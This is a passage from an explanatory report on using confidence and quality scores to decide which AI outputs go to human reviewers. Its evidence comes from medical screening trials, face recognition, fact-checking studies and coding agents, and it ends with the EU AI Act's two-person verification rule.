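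The clinicians treated three patients without AI, then six with it. For the last six, 125 clinicians saw all the software's predictions. The other 134 saw only some of them, and for the rest the screen showed "the model defers to you". The table covers the conditions the router marked as likely errors.

| | Correct decisions | Patients who needed treatment but didn't get it | Patients treated unnecessarily |
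|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| Prediction shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| Prediction withheld, with deferral message | 55% | 42% | 41% |

The drop from 62% to 50% directly measures over-reliance, because nearly all of the predictions shown were wrong. Withholding the predictions removed the extra unnecessary treatment but not the extra missed treatment. The difference between 55% and 62% could be due to chance, but the rise in missed treatment from 31% to 42% was statistically significant. Tiredness might explain part of this rise, since clinicians always saw the patients without AI first, but tired clinicians would probably have made more errors of both kinds.

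Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have taken a missing prediction to mean that the disease was absent, especially when they could see predictions for other diseases. Every clinician had to confirm beforehand that a deferral did not indicate whether the disease was present. Missed treatment rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such software and by 2 points among those who had. However, this comparison was exploratory, and the experienced group also included more physicians.

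Review still helped in this experiment. Clinicians were wrong on 45% of the withheld cases, while the model was wrong on about 89% of them because the router used the true diagnoses to choose which predictions to withhold. A real router can't select errors so precisely. In the opening example, only 35% of the model's answers in the review pile are wrong, so reviewers with a 45% error rate would do worse than the model. Clinicians would probably make fewer errors on that pile, though, because it includes many cases that the model got right.

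Partial deferral also occurs when a system marks a few doubtful claims in a long text written by a language model. Reviewers might then read the unmarked claims less carefully, or accept a marked claim because the surrounding text is persuasive. Neither experiment tested this, so an organisation that reviews language model output should not assume that either result applies. It could compare reviewers who see the model's answer from the start with reviewers who write down their own answer first.

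### Deferral in medical screening

Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis*, built a router called CoDoC for diagnostic models that hospitals can't modify. CoDoC's only input is the model's score for a scan. It uses past cases with known outcomes to estimate the scores at which clinicians were right more often than the model, and it sends scans with those scores to clinicians. The hospital chooses how heavily a missed disease counts relative to a false alarm.

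The tests of CoDoC used past scans for which the clinicians' decisions were already on record. The British breast-screening test covered 25,856 women. For scans that CoDoC handed over, it used the decision of the usual two readers, with a third opinion if necessary. The tuberculosis test used chest X-rays from Dhaka, radiologists' readings and five commercial AI products. Each cell in the table gives sensitivity, the share of people with the disease whom the method identifies, followed by specificity, the share of people without the disease whom it clears.

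| Task | Clinicians alone | Model alone | CoDoC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, UK | 67.6%, 96.1% | 64.9%, 93.9% | 68.3%, 96.9% |
| Tuberculosis, product 3 | 89.4%, 62.4% | 89.7%, 62.7% | 89.2%, 67.7% |
| Tuberculosis, product 5 | 89.4%, 62.4% | 92.8%, 69.1% | 91.8%, 71.7% |

In breast screening, CoDoC had a higher specificity than the clinicians at a similar sensitivity, and it reduced human readings per woman from 2.1 to 0.7. It also improved on three of the five tuberculosis products. Product 3 was about as accurate as the radiologists, but they made errors on different X-rays, so choosing between them could improve accuracy. Product 5 was clearly better than the radiologists, and using CoDoC with it raised specificity but lowered sensitivity, with no overall improvement.

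Dvijotham and colleagues then checked whether a better router could have helped. They let CoDoC hand over cases in up to ten separate score ranges, fitted directly to the test cases. This is not a fair test of a router's performance, but it shows the most that any router could gain from the confidence score alone. For the two strongest tuberculosis products, the gain was still close to zero. A router with other information, such as the X-ray itself, might do better.

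CoDoC's results depend on the assumption, which Bondi and Jabbour tested, that clinicians are equally accurate whether or not they know a model has handed them the scan. The recorded decisions came from clinicians' ordinary work, where they did not have this information. Their accuracy could rise or fall if they did.

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) avoided this problem by changing how radiologists worked. It randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to AI-supported screening or standard screening, in which two radiologists read every examination. As Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, software gave each examination in the AI group a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each examination that scored 1 to 9, and two read each that scored 10, roughly the highest-risk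 tenth.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that the AI group needed 44.2% fewer readings than the other group (61,248 against 109,692). Radiologists found 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the other, with almost the same rate of false positives. The trial's main measure was interval cancers, which screening doesn't detect and which are diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other. The difference could be due to chance, but the results rule out a 20% increase, the trial's preset limit. Sensitivity was 80.5% in the AI group and 73.8% in the other, and specificity was 98.5% in both.

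This is the strongest evidence here that a score can safely direct human effort, but the score estimates the risk of cancer, not the risk that the software is wrong. An obvious tumour gets a 10 even though the software has made no mistake, while a tumour that the software misses gets a low score and only one reader. In earlier studies of the same software, 87% to 90% of the cancers found at screening had a score of 10, compared with 45% of interval cancers.

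The trial tested more than routing. Radiologists could see the risk score for every examination. For scores of 8 to 10, the software also marked suspicious areas after the radiologist's first look. Radiologists had instructions to call back women in the highest 1% of risk unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. The extra detections probably came from these features, because removing a second reader is unlikely to find more cancers by itself. A person read every examination, so the trial did not test letting a model handle cases alone.

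### Face examiners and poor pictures

Face examiners are trained to judge whether two pictures show the same person. On good pictures, they are about as accurate as the best software. *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* compared examiners, neural networks and super-recognisers (people with an exceptional natural ability to recognise faces) on 20 difficult pairs of pictures typical of high-quality casework. It found that the three groups had equivalent accuracy and that all were more accurate than untrained people. Group decisions by forensic laboratories were more accurate than individual ones.

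A quality score sends the worst pictures to review. Bacci, Briers and Steyn (2024), in *Prioritising quality*, note that poor images reduce accuracy in both human comparison and automated recognition. *The Effect of Image Quality and Forensic Expertise in Facial Image Comparisons* studied the kind of pictures that surveillance cameras supply to courts, testing forensic experts and untrained people on 30 pairs. The experts made significantly fewer errors overall, but the paper singles out their advantage on high-quality pairs.

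Whether review helps also depends on the type of error. A low quality score mainly predicts false non-matches. *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* found that examiners made fewer false identifications than other groups but missed just as many true matches. Examiners may therefore be little better than untrained staff at avoiding the error that prompted the referral. They could still do better than the matcher, as people did on very poor images in a 2016 comparison cited by Best-Rowden and Jain. However, today's matchers are much more accurate.

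A border officer can look at the traveller's face and ask for another document, which gives the officer an advantage over an examiner who has only the pictures. Madras and colleagues' framework allows for such extra information, which raises h without changing p. In forensic work, it is often impossible to take another picture, and the examiner must use the same poor image on which the matcher failed. Results from one setting therefore don't show how well review would work in the other.

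### Workload and tiredness

Sending fewer cases to people saves time, but the estimated saving depends on how long each review is assumed to take. Bondi and colleagues estimate that their router would cut a month's work on roughly 109,000 pictures from 302 hours to about three. The 302 hours is based on ten seconds per picture, although they say that easy pictures take about one second. If easy pictures took one second each, checking everything would take about 33 hours. The router would then save about 30 hours, which is still a large saving but about a tenth of the original estimate.

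The remaining cases are also harder on average, so the time per case should rise. Clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment rated cases as slightly more difficult when the model deferred (1.27 on a scale from 1 to 4) than when they worked without AI (1.17). That experiment took about 20 minutes and Bondi's took 20 to 30, so neither measured reviewers' accuracy after several hours of difficult cases. MASAI's radiologists worked under normal conditions for more than a year and a half, but most of their examinations were low-risk.

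Human intervention also burdens the person being checked. *Quality Measures in Biometric Systems* points out that rejecting a sample adds expense and inconvenience, whether the system then falls back on a human or another biometric.

### Testing review in a given deployment

If an organisation has the model's answers, the reviewers' past decisions and the correct outcomes for the same cases, it can start by repeating CoDoC's test of the most that any threshold could gain. If even a router fitted to the test cases brings no improvement, there is little point in using that score to decide which cases to defer. An improvement is a reason to continue, but not proof that deferral will help, because reviewers may behave differently when they know a model has deferred.

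The next step is to measure both the model and the reviewers on the cases that the score would send to review:

1. Take a random sample of these cases, such as 200, and save the model's answer to each.
2. Have the usual reviewers decide them during normal work, with the same screen, deferral message and time limit that they would have in practice.
3. Establish the correct answers independently, from later outcomes or from a panel that sees neither the model's answer nor the reviewer's.
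4. Count the model's errors that reviewers corrected and the right answers that they spoiled.

Suppose reviewers correct 45 of the model's 70 errors and spoil 25 of its 130 right answers. The 200 cases now contain 50 errors, a rate of 25%, for a net gain of 20 cases. If review made no real difference, chance would typically produce a net gain or loss of about √(45 + 25), or 8.4 cases. The gain of 20 is about 2.4 times as large, so it is probably real. If the net gain per case were half as large, the organisation would need about four times as many cases to be equally sure.

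Measuring the reviewers' error rate requires correct answers obtained independently of their decisions. If the organisation treats those decisions as correct, the measured error rate is zero by definition. An assessor trained on them would also learn the reviewers' mistakes.

The count should separate types of error when some do more harm than others, because overall accuracy does not distinguish them. In Jabbour and colleagues' experiment, withholding predictions raised overall accuracy but left missed treatment as common as before. They note that, in these patients, missing a treatment may do more harm than giving an unnecessary one.

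An organisation can test how best to present cases by randomly assigning them to reviewers who see no message, only the deferral message, or the message and the model's answer. If acting on the experimental decisions would be unsafe, the organisation can record them while specialists decide the real cases. Comparing the three groups separates the effect of the display from the difficulty of the cases, which the trial in Sweden could not do.

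## What each kind of score implies for routing cases

Some doubtful cases don't need a reviewer. An operator can retake a blurred picture, and a hard question can go from a small language model to a larger one. The options depend on when the score is available and whether it indicates the cause of the likely failure. The table pairs each kind of score with the route it suits best.

| Kind of score | When it is available | Best use | Main weakness |
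|---|---|---|---|
| Utility | Before the matcher runs | Retake the sample or try another biometric | Doesn't explain the fault |
| Perceived quality and conformance | Before the matcher runs | Tell the user what to fix | Flags faults that the matcher tolerates |
| Assessor | Before the model answers | Choose which model or person gets the case | Weak on unfamiliar tasks |
| Post-answer confidence | Before anyone acts on the answer | Hold back the answer for a final check | Misses errors that the model repeats |
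| The model's own request for help | During a task | Pause a long task | Fails if the model doesn't detect the problem |

### Retaking the sample

Utility scores raise many false alarms, so they suit a quick response, such as retaking the picture. Suppose 10 of 1,000 travellers' pictures would fail to match, and the 50 lowest-scoring pictures include six of them. If every low score triggers a retake, and this fixes five of the six, 50 retakes reduce failures from ten to five. If an officer checked those 50 travellers instead, 44 of the checks would be unnecessary. A sensible system retakes the picture once or twice, then switches to a fingerprint or an officer, because another picture from a badly placed camera will probably have the same fault. The operator should also compare retake rates between groups of people, since a small gap in scores can cause a large gap in rejections.

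The European Union's Entry/Exit System, which registers the faces and fingerprints of travellers from outside the EU, has different rules for each. The rule quoted in *Open-Source Face Image Quality* (Busch, 2024) requires officials to check at enrolment that fingerprints meet set thresholds, using the utility score from NFIQ 2.0 or a newer version. For faces, the rules require a picture that complies with a 2011 ISO/IEC standard for frontal portraits and leave the check to each country, as *Constraints in the Implementation of Operational Systems* (eu-LISA, 2021) explains.

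The face rules therefore rest on conformance. *Facial Metrics for EES (EESFM)* (Merkle, Rathgeb and colleagues, 2022) lists the standard's requirements, which include pose, expression, lighting, glasses and head coverings. Busch (2024), in *Biometric Sample Quality*, argues that travellers need to know which of these requirements their picture fails. Software can't check some requirements, such as whether someone processed the picture after taking it. A compliant picture may still fail to match, so an operator also needs a utility score. OFIQ, the open-source software described earlier, provides both conformance checks and a utility score. Biometric Update's *EU-LISA takes on maintenance responsibilities for OFIQ* reports that the EU agency is taking over its upkeep.

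A retake is most useful at enrolment, because the stored sample becomes the reference for later comparisons. In the Entry/Exit System design that eu-LISA (2022) presented, the central system stores quality values and uses only samples above a quality threshold when it compares one person with everyone on record. A traveller with a poor stored sample might therefore go undetected when registering again under another name. To confirm a claimed identity, the system can use either fingerprints or the face, so if one sample is poor, it can use the other.

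Some agencies can't ask for a new picture. The US Office of Biometric Identity Management, where Halfen and colleagues worked, gets its images from other agencies and planned to give the better ones more weight. Suppose a new picture has a similarity of 0.9 with a good stored picture of someone and 0.4 with a poor one. The plain average is 0.65, but with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 it is 0.80. If the threshold for a match is 0.7, the weighting turns a non-match into a match. Weighting can't help when every stored picture is poor. NIST points out that average quality scores can show which sites, seasons or times of day produce bad pictures, and the office could pass this on to the agency that runs the cameras.

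### Choosing a route before the answer

An assessor's main advantage is that the organisation doesn't pay for answers it won't use, but this saving is usually trivial when the alternative is human review. Suppose an answer costs 5 cents, a review costs $10 and an undetected error costs $100. Skipping the answers for 200 reviewed cases a day saves $10. If waiting for a post-answer score helps the same 200 reviews catch one more error, it saves $100. Reviewing a case before the model answers also prevents the model's answer from misleading the reviewer.

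A pre-answer score makes more sense when answers are slow or expensive, or when the alternative is another model. Yang and colleagues also trained Qwen3-1.7B to choose which mathematics questions to hand to a much larger model, which took about half a second per question. Handing over the 96 questions it chose raised overall accuracy from 60% to 73%, compared with 65% when 96 questions were chosen at random. An assessor could choose the questions without any change to the small model, but the organisation should first test the assessor on its own kind of question.

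### Checking answers before release

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) tested post-answer confidence on fact-checking. They asked people and an AI rater whether each of 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models was accurate. The AI rater searched the web and judged each sentence 50 times. Its verdict was the most common judgment, and its confidence was the share of the 50 judgments that matched it. When confidence was 62% or lower, the majority verdict of several people replaced the AI's.

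| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People alone, majority verdict | 80.6% |
| AI alone | 87.7% |
| AI, with people deciding the low-confidence sentences | 89.3% |
| The same, with people also seeing the AI's search results and evidence | 91.3% |

The combination worked because people were better than the AI on the 280 low-confidence sentences. The AI got 60.5% of these right, compared with 71.3% for people alone and 84.5% for people with the evidence. Jain and colleagues chose the threshold using the same sentences, so the results are probably slightly better than they would be on new ones.

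The majority verdicts also took a lot of labour, since 280 sentences at an average of 5.5 ratings each need about 1,500 ratings. A single person with the evidence was right on 75.1% of those sentences, which would give an overall accuracy of about 89.8%. Even unlimited reviewers would miss about 125 of the AI's roughly 236 errors, because those were in sentences above the threshold, which no person would check.

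What reviewers see also affects their accuracy. When people saw the AI's reasoning and verdict as well as its evidence, they did worse than unassisted people on the sentences the AI had got wrong. In a later round, with more practised raters, the evidence no longer helped, and showing everything, including the AI's confidence, lowered accuracy. An organisation therefore needs to retest what it shows reviewers as they gain experience.

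A larger follow-up, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), found no such gain on average. It used 3,957 questions from eight datasets on tasks such as detecting deception or unsafe plans. Anthropic's Sonnet model got 65.3% right, and groups of three people got 62.5%. The model and the groups often erred on different questions, so a router that always chose a correct answer when either had one would have reached 78.0%. The researchers tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence score, calibration method and human–model pairing. Even when they used the test results to pick the best routing rule for each combination, accuracy averaged 0.3 percentage points below that of the better member of the pair alone.

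The scores were probably too weak for this purpose. Sonnet's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.73, and agreement among the three people, which indicates how reliable their verdict is, had an AUROC of only 0.64. The rules also had to work across very different tasks, whereas Jain and colleagues set one threshold for one task. An organisation should therefore check that its reviewers do better than the model on low-scoring cases before it uses post-answer confidence to choose cases for review.

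*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), also from Google DeepMind, mentions another design, in which people and AI both rate every case and a rule combines their ratings. People then also see the cases where the AI is confident but wrong, though they save no time because they still review everything.

### Pausing a long task

A coding agent can pause to ask for help or for approval of a risky step, such as deleting files. This is attractive for long tasks because some problems appear only midway. An agent may discover after an hour that the software depends on a missing component, a problem that no score based on the original request could have predicted.

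The estimates in Kaddour and colleagues' experiment would have been a poor guide for deciding when to pause. Three quarters of the way through, they averaged 17% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 67% for Gemini 3 Pro, although both solved about a quarter of the tasks. If each agent had paused whenever its estimate fell below 50%, Claude would have paused on at least about two thirds of its tasks, because estimates that average 17% can be 50% or higher at most 34% of the time. Gemini would probably have paused much less often, despite failing slightly more. Claude's extra pauses would also have been poorly targeted, since the falling estimates were of little use for finding failures.

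How well an approval step works also depends on the person approving. In Shi and colleagues' study, groups of three people correctly judged 89.7% of detailed unsafe agent plans. This fell to 81.2% when a model offered three possible answers with reasons, and to 84.9% when a model split the task into parts and filled in most of the answers. These plans came from a benchmark. A developer might judge a coding agent's plan better because they know the project, or worse because they have already approved 50 harmless requests that day.

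Frequent pauses for approval use up reviewers' time quickly. If an agent pauses 20 times per task, 200 reviews a day cover only ten tasks. A better design would require approval for a short list of actions that are hard to undo, whatever the agent's confidence, and let the agent ask for help at any other time. Reviewers would then check those actions even when the agent hasn't detected a problem, and the agent could still raise problems that nobody anticipated.

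### When difficulty rises but staffing doesn't

Suppose an organisation handles 1,000 cases a day and has staff for 200 reviews. On an ordinary day, as in the opening example, the 100 lowest-scoring cases contain 45 errors, the next 100 contain 25, the next 300 contain 20 and the top 500 contain 10. On such a day, a fixed threshold set just above the 200 lowest scores gives the same result as always reviewing the 200 lowest-scoring cases.

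Then a batch of harder cases arrives. Each score still corresponds to the same error rate, but low scores are more common. There are now 200 cases in each of the two lowest score ranges and 300 in each of the two highest, with 166 errors in total. The fixed threshold sends 400 cases to review, twice what the staff can handle.

| | Ordinary day, either rule | Hard day, fixed threshold | Hard day, worst 200 |
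|---|---|---|---|
| Sent to review | 200, with 70 errors | 400, with 140 errors | 200, with 90 errors |
| Accepted without review | 800, with 30 errors | 600, with 26 errors | 800, with 76 errors |
| Risk | 3.75% | 4.3% | 9.5% |
| Cases waiting at the end of the day | 0 | 200 | 0 |

The fixed threshold keeps risk nearly steady but creates a backlog of 1,000 cases after five hard days. The backlog doesn't shrink when ordinary days return, because 200 new cases arrive for review each day and the staff can review only 200. Sending only the worst 200 cases each day avoids a backlog but more than doubles the risk, because on each hard day the organisation accepts 200 cases that each have a one-in-four chance of being wrong. Staff can't detect this from the size of the queue, which stays the same.

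A fixed threshold with no plan for overflow gives the worst outcome. If reviewers take cases in order of arrival and managers release whatever remains at the end of the day, the 200 released cases contain about 70 errors. Adding the 26 errors above the threshold gives 96 errors in 800 cases, a risk of 12%. Sorting the queue by score would reduce the risk to 9.5%.

The better rule depends on whether cases can wait. A visa office can use a fixed threshold, let the queue grow for a few days and bring in extra staff. A service that must answer within minutes has to review the 200 cases with the worst scores, but it should also count how many cases fall below the old threshold. When that number doubles, managers can decide whether to add reviewers or accept fewer cases. All these figures assume that reviewers correct the errors they receive.

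A model that decides for itself when to hand over behaves like a fixed threshold, in that the number of handovers depends on how hard the cases are. On a set of mathematics problems graded by difficulty, the Qwen3-4B model that Yang and colleagues trained attempted 90.7% of the easiest problems and 5.8% of the hardest. At 1,000 problems a day, it would hand over 93 if they were all from the easiest level and 942 if they were all from the hardest. An organisation that uses such a model needs a way to rank the handovers when there are too many to review.

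### Auditing accepted cases

Reviewers see only low-scoring cases, so the organisation also has to audit a random sample of the accepted ones. The calculation used earlier for resetting a threshold also gives an upper bound p on the error rate after a clean audit of n cases:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

An audit that finds no errors therefore shows, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below about 3% if it covered 100 cases, or about 0.3% if it covered 1,000. One error in the sample raises the bound to about 4.7/n, which is 4.7% for 100 cases and 0.47% for 1,000.

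On an ordinary day, when risk is 3.75%, an audit of 100 accepted cases would find about four errors, and would find none only about 2% of the time. On a hard day under the worst-200 rule, it would find nine or ten, which would reveal the higher risk. If auditors miss a third of the errors, an audit of 100 that finds no errors shows only that the error rate is below 4.5%.

Audits take staff time away from reviews. Suppose the organisation moves 20 of its 200 daily reviews to audits. The model is wrong on about a quarter of cases just below the threshold, so accepting 20 more of them lets through about five more errors a day, and the audits catch about one. In return, the organisation collects 1,000 audited cases in 50 working days. If the model or the mix of cases changes during that time, the result is an average over the period and may understate the current risk. On easy days, a fixed threshold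 sends fewer than 200 cases to review, and staff can use the spare time for extra audits.

### Identifications that two people must confirm

For some uses, the law requires human review whatever the score. *Article 14* of the EU's AI Act bars users of a remote biometric identification system from acting on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. A match with 99.9% confidence needs the same two checks as a doubtful one, so 50 matches a day would take 100 of the 200 reviews. A score could still decide which matches people check first.

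Remote identification means finding out who someone is without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing them with a database. The European Commission's *Recital 17* excludes systems that only confirm a person's claimed identity. In the European Commission's *Biometrics*, identifying a burglary suspect from a security camera counts as remote identification, but comparing a driver's fingerprint with the one on their identity card at the roadside does not. An airport gate that compares a traveller with their own passport should therefore fall outside the two-person rule.

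The two-person rule also does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where it would be disproportionate under EU or national law. Article 14's general duties still apply to high-risk systems in these areas. People who oversee such a system must be able to override its output or stop it, and the provider must help them stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much.

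The two-person rule protects against false matches that someone acts on. It doesn't require anyone to look for matches the system missed, the errors that low image quality mainly predicts. An agency that wants to find missed matches still needs quality scores and audits of searches that returned no match.

None of these duties applies yet. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 December 2027 as the start date for this group of high-risk systems, following amendments made in 2026. Under the amended text in *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, a high-risk system already in use on that date is covered only if its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. AI components of the EU's large shared databases, such as the Entry/Exit System,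 have until 31 December 2030 if they were in service before 2 August 2027.
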